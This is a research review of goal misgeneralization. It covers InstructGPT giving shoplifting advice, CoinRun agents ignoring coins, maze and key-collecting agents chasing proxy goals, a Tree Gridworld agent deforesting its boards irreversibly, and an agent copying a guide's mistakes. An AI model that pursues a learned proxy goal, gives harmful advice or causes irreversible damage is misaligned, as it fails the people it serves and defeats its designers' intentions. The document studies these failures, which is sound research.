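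This account works only if the labelers did not reward such advice. If they preferred it to a refusal, InstructGPT was doing what its training favored, and the failure is reward misspecification. There is good reason to suspect that they did prefer it, because Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. The researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They attribute the shoplifting answer to prioritizing helpfulness in the training data, and say they let the model produce harmful answers when users asked for them.

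One of the InstructGPT authors gave Shah and colleagues a less definite answer, guessing that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions had been quite noisy, with some labelers preferring them and others not. The formula behind the reward model shows why that matters. The difference between the rewards for two answers represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer the first:

r(first) − r(second) = log(q / (1 − q))

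where q is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. If 60 percent of labelers would choose the shoplifting advice over a refusal, a reward model that had learned their preferences would score the advice about 0.4 higher, and training would favor it. If only 40 percent would choose it, the refusal would score higher by the same amount, and giving the advice could be goal misgeneralization. At 50 percent the reward would not distinguish the two answers at all.

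Ouyang and colleagues do not report how labelers split on questions like this one. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time across all tasks, but most comparisons had only one labeler. It is also unclear how rare such questions were. The researchers report sensitive content in 6.9 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model and 0.9 percent of those used for the written demonstrations, but sensitive content does not necessarily involve a request for help with a crime.

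InstructGPT learned from the reward model's scores, not directly from the labelers. Even if every labeler would have rejected the shoplifting advice, a reward model trained on few such questions might have learned to score informative answers highly on any subject. In that case, the reward model would have misgeneralized, and InstructGPT would have given the kind of answer its training rewarded. Scoring the advice and a refusal with the original reward model would show which one the training favored.

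On the published evidence, reward misspecification seems the likelier explanation, because the labelers' instructions are direct evidence for it. Ngo and colleagues also cite the case as an example of goal misgeneralization, but describe it as speculative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. For example, labelers might have rewarded full answers to mildly harmful questions, and the model might then have answered dangerous questions just as fully, which no labeler would have approved.

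## How to build an experiment that leaves the goal ambiguous

Both definitions apply to systems that are already trained. To produce a case of goal misgeneralization deliberately, researchers choose an intended goal and a proxy goal that require the same behavior throughout training. They vary the training enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations, then test the agent in situations where the two goals require different behavior.

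For example, a simulated delivery robot could move one cell at a time through an office floor plan. The intended goal is to pick up a parcel. The robot gains 1 point the first time it enters the parcel's cell, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes quick routes worth slightly more. Each episode lasts 200 steps. In every training building, the parcel lies just inside the front door, so going to the door earns exactly as much as going to the parcel.

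The designers vary almost everything else, including the walls, the desks, the robot's starting place and the side of the building that has the door. If the door were always on the north side, "go north" would be a third goal that fits the training data. For the test, they generate new buildings of the same kind but put the parcel in a random place away from the door. The robot gets no training on these buildings, so Langosco and colleagues call this a zero-shot protocol. They used it in all but one of their experiments with trained agents. In the exception, they deliberately included some randomly placed coins in training, which made the goal less ambiguous.

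### What the design needs, and what it cannot guarantee

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but correlate much less, or even negatively, during testing.

Without varied training, the robot could memorize its routes and would get lost in a new building. The proxy is necessary because the robot earned a high reward in training, so whatever goal it seems to pursue must have coincided with picking up parcels there. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies.

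These conditions make it possible for the robot to learn a wrong goal, but they don't guarantee it, since a robot that learned to fetch parcels would have had the same training and test. Which goal the robot learns depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rely on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often and so gets more frequent feedback. A door that fills a large part of the camera image might be easier to learn than a small brown box, but the box could be easier if it were bright orange and the door were the same color as the wall. Even if the robot goes to the parcel in the test, we still learn something about its inductive bias.

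Shah and colleagues set three requirements for the examples they presented. The system must behave well in training and then badly in a new setting, without any retraining. It must still show clear capabilities in the new setting. It must also be possible to attribute some non-trivial goal to the system, as their definition requires.

If the robot leaves most of the test parcels where they are, it has behaved badly, but the other two requirements need separate evidence. If it steers around the desks and reaches a door 20 steps away in 21 or 22 steps, it has kept its skill, and "go to the door" describes its behavior well. If it bumps into furniture and takes 150 steps to reach the door, it has probably just wandered there.

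Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the test but sets no threshold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a result can fall short of the best possible one without being harmful. They propose comparing it instead with the value the designers would get if they deployed no agent. By this standard, a robot that picks up one parcel in five by accident is slightly useful, provided it breaks nothing. Its behavior may still be a clear case of goal misgeneralization, so an experimenter should report how the score compares with both the best possible policy and no agent.

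### Which buildings separate the two goals

Moving the parcel does not always separate the goals. If it lies in a narrow corridor between the robot and the door, a robot heading for the door will pick it up on the way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a precise way to sort such cases. Let V_int(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and V_prox(π; θ) its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if

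argmax_π V_prox(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_int(π; θ)

On such a level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it can never penalize such a policy. This is true of all the robot's training buildings and of the building with the parcel in the corridor.

A level is C-distinguishing, for a constant C of at least 0, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has

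V_int(π; θ) < max_π′ V_int(π′; θ) − C

In a distinguishing level, at least one way of pursuing the proxy goal perfectly falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If C is larger, some levels are neither, because perfectly pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce the return on the intended goal, but never by more than C.

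Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor with the door ten steps to its left and the parcel ten steps to its right. A robot that goes straight to the parcel gets 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. A robot that pursues the proxy goal perfectly goes to the door, stays there, and gets 0. The difference is about 0.91, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below that.

Another robot might go to the door, turn round and reach the parcel on the 30th step, for a return of about 0.75. It reaches the door just as quickly, so it is equally good at the proxy goal, but it loses only about 0.17. This is why the full term in the paper is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The definition guarantees that a level penalizes some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, but not necessarily the policy an agent has learned. Designers can force the robot to choose between the door and the parcel by ending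 the episode as soon as it reaches either one.

The definitions also depend on what the agent can reach. If the parcel is in a locked room, every policy gets 0 and the level is non-distinguishing, however far the parcel is from the door. The mazes in the 2025 paper had randomly placed walls and were not checked for a clear path. In one game, where a mouse looks for cheese, the cheese was out of reach in around 7 percent of the levels generated as distinguishing. The paper's method of sorting levels by the position of the cheese is therefore only approximately correct.

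An experiment can then be described by α, the proportion of C-distinguishing levels in training, and β, the larger proportion after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. For the delivery robot, α is 0 and β is close to 1. The paper's theorems about training methods use these two numbers.

### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose the robot picks up 36 percent of the parcels in the test buildings. It may have been looking for some of them, or it may have run over them on its way to the door. The designers can find out by repeating the test with the parcels erased from the robot's camera image but still there to be picked up. If the robot collects 20 percent of these invisible parcels, 20 percent is the rate to expect from a robot that ignores parcels.

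A simple model turns the two rates into an estimate. Let s be the share of episodes in which the robot seeks the parcel and gets it, and b the rate of accidental pickups in the others. The observed rate p is then s + (1 − s)b, so

s = (p − b)/(1 − b)

which here is 0.16/0.8, or 20 percent. An experimenter who skipped this control would have credited the robot with seeking parcels almost twice as often.

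Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both ran this control on the coin game, with slightly different results. Shah et al. trained ten agents with the coin at the end of the level and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they took coins only by accident. Langosco et al. found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that those agents ignored the coin. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks, so both findings may be right.

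The same baseline matters when a test offers two objects. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that an agent heading for one object in a small maze stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80 percent of episodes as a full preference for it. Langosco and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by leaving out mazes in which the agent had to cross one object to reach the other.

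A robot may also miss a parcel because it can't see it. Researchers often shrink the image before passing it to the network, and a small object can vanish, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered when they inspected the images from an earlier maze experiment. Researchers can easily check for this by looking at the test images in the form the network receives them.

A robot that reliably goes to the door may be pursuing something that always coincided with the door in training, such as a doormat or the brightest part of the image. The designers can test this by putting the mat, a lamp and the door in separate rooms and seeing where the robot goes. Langosco and colleagues did something similar with the coin agent, which might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114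 cases where it got that far. This is good evidence that the agent's goal wasn't to reach the wall, but it can't rule out other goals that nobody thought to test.

Training a second robot with parcels scattered throughout the buildings also provides a useful comparison. If that robot misses the test parcels too, they may be too hard to reach, and the first robot's failure is weak evidence about its goal. The 2025 paper includes agents trained only on distinguishing levels, and their scores show how much reward an agent can realistically get when some levels have no solution. A robot that moves at random shows what score to expect by chance.

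The experiment needs to be repeated over several training runs with different seeds, because the same training can produce different proxy goals. A thousand test episodes can measure one robot precisely, but they cover only one training run. If three-quarters of runs produce a robot that goes to the door, ten runs will all produce one about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), so a unanimous result from ten runs doesn't rule out a sizable minority of exceptions. Averages can also hide exceptions. In one of their gridworlds, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition and discarded the best and worst performers before averaging the rest. This makes the average steadier but is likely to exclude unusual agents.

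### How much searching an example takes

These controls can show that a particular agent learned a particular wrong goal, but not how often that happens, because researchers choose which environments to build and which results to publish. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, and that such examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

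As one of the researchers roughly remembered it, the agent that followed its partner to the colored spheres and the InstructGPT example had needed no "coaxing", and a test in which a language model asked needless questions before doing arithmetic had worked immediately.

A gridworld with monsters, shields and apples took much more work. The researchers wanted the agent to learn to collect shields while monsters were around, then keep collecting them when it should have switched to apples. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so they made the monsters faster. In some versions it never learned to plan a competent path. They also tried many ideas they never published. In one, they guessed that a language model used to summarizing news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it behaved strangely in general and did not seem to be competently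 pursuing a wrong goal.

Some of this adjustment is legitimate, because an agent that can't plan a path fails the first of Langosco and colleagues' conditions, and any fair test has to fix that. But if researchers try 20 environments and publish only the five that produced the failure, readers will overestimate how easily it arises, even though those five cases are real.

Designers can also make the proxy goal easier to learn. In one game from the 2025 paper, the cheese lies on a dish in training and apart from it in the test. The agent observes the game as a stack of grids. To elicit a clearer failure, the researchers recorded the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one. When they recorded the dish in only one grid, agents were fairly robust even if training had included few levels that distinguished the two goals. The researchers reported both versions, so readers can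 see how much of the failure the extra grids produced.

Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach in which experimenters vary the features that stayed fixed in training and measure what fraction of these changes lead to goal misgeneralization. For the delivery robot, the features might include the parcel's place by the door, the lighting, the color of the carpet and the absence of people. Most of these changes would probably do nothing or make the robot clumsier. The fraction that sent it competently to the wrong place would be its rate of goal misgeneralization, though only for that robot and that list of features.

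Brown and Young came closer to this than the earlier demonstrations did. They trained agents to reach objects of various shapes and colors in small mazes, then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects instead of picking one proxy in advance. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it ran out of time before reaching either. Recording timeouts separately keeps failures of skill from being counted as preferences.

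They also tested whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. They gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B))

No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the data and used them to predict the choices in the rest. Across 108 agents, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90 percent of the held-out pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because each of these agents had seen only one object at a time.

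A sweep like this makes it much harder to publish only the striking cases. But it covers only one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so an agent's preferences might have been different with another seed.

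## Agents that learned a direction, a place, a colour or a means

The first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in trained agents were much narrower than Brown and Young's sweep. Langosco and colleagues adapted three Procgen games into four experiments. In each, the training levels left the goal ambiguous, and a change in the test levels exposed the ambiguity.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent usually did |
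|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Ran on to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | Yellow diagonal line, randomly placed | Red diagonal line and yellow gem, both randomly placed | Went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

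The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours per run on a single graphics processor. Their networks received only the current screen and kept no record of earlier ones. In each experiment, the behavior was consistent across several training seeds.

The coin agent seems to have learned a direction as its proxy, and the cheese agent a place. The agent trained on the yellow line learned a perceptual proxy, recognizing its target by colour when the designers might have meant shape. The key collector learned an instrumental proxy, since it pursued keys that were useful only as a means to the intended goal.

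### Moving right and going to the corner

In the test levels, the coin agent could still get past enemies and obstacles, but it often reached the end without the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted only those episodes as goal misgeneralization, not those in which the agent died or got stuck.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent reaches the right-hand wall and jumps up and down against it indefinitely. Forgetting the coin can't explain this, because the coin is still on the screen behind the agent.

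The first maze experiment resembles the coin experiment, with cheese in place of the coin, but its proxy is harder to pursue. Kruskal's algorithm, which generates the mazes, connects all the cells without making loops, so there is only one route between any two cells. The route to the top right corner often leads down or left for a while, and an agent that just preferred moving up and right would get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent found its way to the corner in mazes it had never seen, so it is better described as having learned a place than a direction.

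*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the forum post that announced the results, grouped both agents together as having learned a simple preference among actions. (jbkjr is Koch's username.) A reader objected that navigating to a corner seems much more complex than always moving right. The 2022 paper lists directional and location proxies separately.

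*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reproduces the corner result in a rebuilt version of the game that places walls differently. The agents observe grids rather than a shrunken image, so the cheese can't disappear from view. When the cheese was always in the top left corner during training, the agents did well on new levels of that kind. They did badly on levels with the cheese elsewhere, but scored highly there on a separate measure that rewarded them for reaching the corner.

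### Yellow things or lines

In the second maze experiment, the yellow line was placed at random in every training maze, so the agent could not learn to find it by direction or location. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points.

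Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. In the coin and cheese tests, the training reward can still be used to judge the agent, because there is still a coin or a piece of cheese to collect. That isn't possible in this test, because the only object in each training maze was both yellow and a line, so a reward for yellow things and a reward for lines would have produced exactly the same training. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization *if* the agent is meant to collect lines. A designer who wanted yellow objects would be satisfied with the same agent, so the experiment is better evidence about inductive bias than about failure.

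The yellow-line result is narrow evidence even about inductive bias. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black had the weakest. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues, whose agents preferred color, also used a convolutional network, so that design can't be the whole explanation. The particular colors and shapes and the details of training probably matter too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the yellow-line task and found that the preference could change when only the random seed changed.

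### Collecting keys that open nothing

The keys-and-chests experiment, which follows Barnett's proposal, is the only one of the four in which the proxy was imperfect even in training, because an agent that collected keys and never touched a chest would have received no reward. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the learned goal more loosely, as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests.

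They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal partly because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests. They compare it with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. Learning an instrumental proxy may therefore be sensible until circumstances change.

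In the test levels, half of the keys were useless, but the agent made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest. Such a detour can reduce the return only slightly if the agent then comes back to the chest. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 60-step detour leaves the last chest worth 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94 percent, of its value without the delay. However, the agents' average return was much lower in the test than in training, and one reason may be that they did not always come back. The game displays the collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened.

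Judging when an agent has collected too many keys is also harder than it looks. Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with one key a step to its left, another key two steps beyond that, and two chests 20 and 21 steps to its right. If it takes the nearer key straight to a chest, it opens that chest on step 22, then goes back for the other key and opens the second chest on step 69. If it collects both keys first, it opens the chests on steps 26 and 27. The first chest opens four steps later but the second opens 42 steps earlier, so an agent whose only goal was to open chests would collect both keys first.

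*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* computes the best possible return for each level and uses it in some of its training methods. With three keys and ten chests, there are 6 orders in which to collect the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two so that the mouse always has a key when it opens a chest. That makes 21,600 sequences to check. Agents that had trained almost entirely on levels with few keys carried more keys in the test and earned less reward, so the failure recurred in this version of the task.

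*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which navigated small grids written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

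But the cause may be quite different from the one in the maze, because Arghal and colleagues did not train the model on grids where keys were useful. The model may have associated keys with progress because of the text it had learned from, or because the prompt explained what keys and doors do.

### What the critic valued

The coin agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues investigated this by examining the critic separately from the policy.

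The critic estimated values for 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to assign a high value to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there.

When jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin and ran the published CoinRun agent from *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), it went past the coin to the end of the level, just as their own did. The paper had given some reason to expect otherwise, because when Jacob Hilton and colleagues traced the critic's estimates back to objects on the screen, the coin seemed to raise them. But they were studying the ordinary game, in which a coin on the screen also means that the end of the level is near.

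Langosco and colleagues also measured how much a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's estimate. The estimate was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, but it was occasionally sensitive to the coin, and they concluded that the coin might still have some influence. The comparison of 950 images is a more direct test, because it shows how the estimate changes when a coin is present. An average could still hide an effect if the coin raised the estimate in some scenes and lowered it in others.

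### Through the wall

Judging by the critic's estimates, the agent should go to the end wall and stay there. In the test with the permeable wall, however, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th step, when the agent was just short of the wall, but the agent carried on into places where the estimate was lower.

An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there or turned back, so the result favors "move right". The result is also unlikely to be luck, because if the agent had stopped at the wall even 3 percent of the time, the chance of 114 crossings in a row would have been only about 3 percent. But "move right" and "get as far right as possible" would both take the agent through the wall, so the crossings are not evidence for one over the other.

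The actor and the critic learned different proxies even though they trained together on the same levels and shared their image-processing layers, with only the last layers of the network separate. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. A more specific explanation, which their experiment does not test, is that the actor and the critic had different problems to solve.

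The critic had to predict a number. The coin is worth 10 points, so if an agent is k steps from the coin and certain to reach it, the correct estimate is roughly

V ≈ 10 × 0.999ᵏ

The discounted reward is about 8.2 at 200 steps from the coin and 9.8 at 20 steps. The true values early in a level are lower still, because the character may die on the way. To predict them, the critic had to estimate how close the end of the level was, and a tall wall is a good sign that the end is near. The actor only had to choose a move, and moving right was usually correct at any distance, so choosing well rarely required estimating how far away the end was.

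The critic also couldn't correct the actor during the test, because it affects the policy only through training updates. Suppose it valued the position at the wall at 9 and the position beyond it at 6. If training had continued on these levels, stepping through the wall would have given

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3

and the training method would have made that step less likely. But the wall was solid throughout training, so the actor was never penalized for trying to go past it.

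Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy. They note that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. A designer who checked only the critic might find that it valued the coin correctly and still deploy an agent that ran past the coin.

### How completely the agent ignored the coin

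The control with an invisible coin showed that Langosco and colleagues' agents reached the coin slightly more often than accident would explain. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar gap of 3.63 points between their agent and a simple baseline, but they think accidental pickups could account for all of it. Over 50,000 test levels, their agent got the coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that cycled through moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, regardless of what was on the screen. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives to pass more coins and should pick up more of them by accident. Armstrong and colleagues then trained the agent further to seek the coin, using a reward it had inferred and a single bit of human feedback. It got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels after this training, so the original agent was missing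 many coins that it could have reached.

Making the coin invisible is a better control because the agent keeps all its other skills. The two studies that did this suggest that seeing the coin has at most a small effect. This seems to be true even of Shah and colleagues' agents, which had a form of memory that Langosco and colleagues' agents lacked. An agent might, for instance, veer toward a coin close to its path but never turn back for one. That would still be clear goal misgeneralization, but "mostly ignores the coin" would be a more accurate description.

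### Is the key collector just following a habit?

One could accept all these results and still doubt that the agents have goals. The key collector, for example, might just have a habit of moving toward the nearest key.

The experiments rule out a habit in the sense of a fixed series of moves, because the test mazes were new and the agent had to find different routes to the keys in each one. But a habit can also be a rule that responds to what is on the screen, such as "go to the nearest key, and if there are no keys left, go to the nearest chest". An agent following this rule would need skill to reach the keys, but it would not need a goal about how many keys it ended up with. It would have done well in training and would collect surplus keys in the test. The reader who commented on the corner result suggested a similar description of the agent, "collect all the keys and then open all the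 chests".

The agent's attempts to reach the keys in its inventory fit the habit explanation quite well. An agent trying to own more keys would gain nothing by pursuing keys it already had, but one that responded to anything resembling a key would still pursue them. This evidence isn't decisive, because an agent trying to own more keys might also mistake the inventory display for keys it had not yet collected.

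The agent may instead have been pursuing the intended goal while wrongly expecting there to be enough chests for its keys. In training, there was always a chest for every key, so an agent that cared only about chests had good reason to pick up every key it could. If it failed to notice that chests had become scarce, it would do the same in the test. The agents in the 2025 version of the game could see every remaining chest, but that doesn't show that they used this information.

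Simple tests could help to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent has time to reach either a single key three steps to its left or a group of four keys six steps to its right, but not both. An agent that wanted as many keys as possible would go right, while one that habitually approached the nearest key would go left. To test for a mistaken belief about the number of chests, the designers could start the agent with a key in hand beside the only chest nearby, with another key ten steps away in the opposite direction. An agent that cared about chests should open that chest first, even if it expected to find many more later. If it went for the second key instead, the mistaken belief would be a poor explanation.

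Langosco and colleagues report neither test. Their results show that the agent continues to collect keys skilfully when most of the benefit has gone, which is enough for their behavioural notion of a goal. They don't show whether the agent is trying to accumulate keys or responding to each key as it appears. The difference would matter for predicting what the agent would do in a new maze, since an agent trying to accumulate keys might pass up a nearby one if doing so let it collect more in total.

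## Proxy goals exposed by longer episodes, self-made change and bad company

Langosco and colleagues exposed their agents' proxy goals by changing which objects a level contained or where they were. Even without such changes by experimenters, a proxy goal can diverge from the intended goal when an episode runs longer than usual, the agent alters its own surroundings, or the agent has a different companion. Shah and colleagues reported an example of each in 2022, alongside their example of a language model doing arithmetic.

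### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Monster Gridworld, an agent shares a 14-by-14 board with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It observes the whole board and the number of shields it is carrying. It earns 1 point for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield. It loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is therefore to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

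Shields matter a lot early on, because the monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn. In one recorded episode, an agent with no shield lost four points in three turns. It then picked up a shield and destroyed a monster on the next turn.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always on the board during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a board without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. Overall, they collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps had experienced boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups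 picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they only walked over them by accident.

The agent trained on short episodes failed only partly. Shah and colleagues write that in their videos it "doesn't switch completely to collecting apples", though it does collect some. Its training was compatible with a range of goals, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them, and its behavior in the test was somewhere between the two.

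After step 25 in this test, there were often no monsters left, and the episode had also run longer than any in the agents' training. Either change could explain their behavior. The agents trained on 100 steps coped well with episodes twice as long, so extra length alone doesn't seem disruptive, but the agents trained on 25 steps faced an eightfold increase. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting these agents on a board with no monsters and watching what they collect in the first 25 steps. Shah and colleagues do not report such a test.

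Language models can also keep pursuing a means after it has served its purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions gave an overall goal, such as reducing emissions, but told the model to pursue a different one first, such as profit, until it met a set target. The longer this first phase lasted, the more the models' later trades departed from the overall goal. The cause is probably different here, because nobody had trained these models on short versions of the task, and Arike and colleagues link the drift to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text the model has already seen.

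### Chopping down the last tree

In Tree Gridworld, the agent lives on a 10-by-10 board with ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. When n trees are left, and n is below ten, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

p = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

With nine trees left, the chance of a new tree appearing on each step is about 0.29. It falls to 0.17 with three trees, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. Most of the damage therefore comes from felling the last tree, which raises the average wait for a new one from about 12 steps to a million. Over a long period the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so it gets the most reward by keeping the board nearly full.

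Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, this one learned continually. Shah and colleagues ran a single policy on 256 copies of the board at once and never reset any of them. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so most boards had ten trees. As it improved, its reward rose to a peak, but it also chopped when only one to three trees were left, and soon most boards had no trees.

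The agent then earned almost no reward for a long time. If all 256 boards were bare, a tree would appear on one of them only about every 3,900 steps. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it chopped readily when a board had seven or more trees and hardly at all when it had fewer, so the boards usually held six to nine. Other training seeds gave the same pattern. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cleared the boards, and the trees never came back.

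To measure how eagerly the agent chopped, they placed it on test boards where every felled tree grew back immediately, and calculated

affinity = (agent's return − random return) / (greedy return − random return)

A random policy has an affinity for trees of 0, and one that always goes for trees has an affinity of 1. The mature agent's affinity was near zero on boards with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven. Since the agent could clearly chop well, its low affinity on sparse boards was due to restraint rather than a lack of skill.

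The agent caused the distribution shift itself by becoming good at chopping. A clumsy agent leaves the board full of trees, so it never experiences the scarcity that makes chopping quickly a mistake. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the general phenomenon, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. They mainly studied systems that use such changes to improve their performance, whereas the tree-chopping agent's changes ruined its performance.

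*More examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that the problem can arise even in continual learning, which has no separate test phase, because each new action can count as a test and all the agent's past experience as training. Continual learning can correct a mistake only if the agent keeps receiving useful experience afterward, which it would not if there were no regrowth.

### A goal or a lesson not yet learned?

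It is debatable whether the agent at its first peak had the goal "chop as fast as possible" or simply had not finished learning. Shah and colleagues argue for the first description because chopping faster had always earned more reward until then. The agent's experience fitted both that goal and sustainable chopping, and the agent then acted on something close to the wrong one. It later recovered and learned restraint under the same reward, which shows that the reward was not at fault.

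Any learner makes mistakes in situations it has barely seen. The agent's affinity on sparse boards was well above zero at the peak, but Shah and colleagues do not say that it was near 1, so "as fast as possible" may be an exaggeration. The long delay before the agent recovered does not show that restraint was hard to learn, because it could learn almost nothing from bare boards. A better test would be to put a copy of the agent from the peak on full boards and measure how much more training it needed to chop sustainably. If it needed much less than a new agent, that would satisfy the condition in Shah and colleagues' definition that the system is capable of the intended goal.

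An earlier game suggests that resets matter. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to harvest apples that grew back faster when more apples were nearby. An area stripped bare stayed bare until the game restored every apple at the end of the 1,000-step episode. A single agent's returns improved steadily, and it learned to harvest sustainably. Groups did go through a collapse, collecting less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly. But each member of a group has an incentive to take apples before the others do, and that incentive can't explain what happened when one agent had a board to itself.

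Describing the first peak as goal misgeneralization is reasonable under a behavioral definition, but it adds little to saying that the agent had learned to chop and had not yet learned when to stop. Tree Gridworld better supports the narrower claim that an agent can do irreversible damage before it gets the experience that would correct its behavior.

The result also needs independent replication. Shah and colleagues did not release the code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes a rebuilt version in which an agent had started learning to chop trees. Reproducing the deforestation was still a next step.

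### Following the wrong guide

The agent that followed its partner to the colored spheres was originally designed to learn by watching others, in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). In a 3D world with obstacles and uneven ground, it had to visit spheres repeatedly in an order that varied between episodes. It always earned 1 point for the first sphere it entered. After that, it earned 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

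In training, an expert bot that moved in the correct order often accompanied the agent. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but following was a good way to find out where to go. The bot vanished and reappeared at random, so the agent also had to remember what it had seen.

The agent learned to copy the bot very faithfully. Every task had two correct directions, and in 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed followed the direction the bot had shown. It copied mistakes too. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that order by itself. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's goal as "follow the red agent", but "repeat what the bot showed" fits this behavior better.

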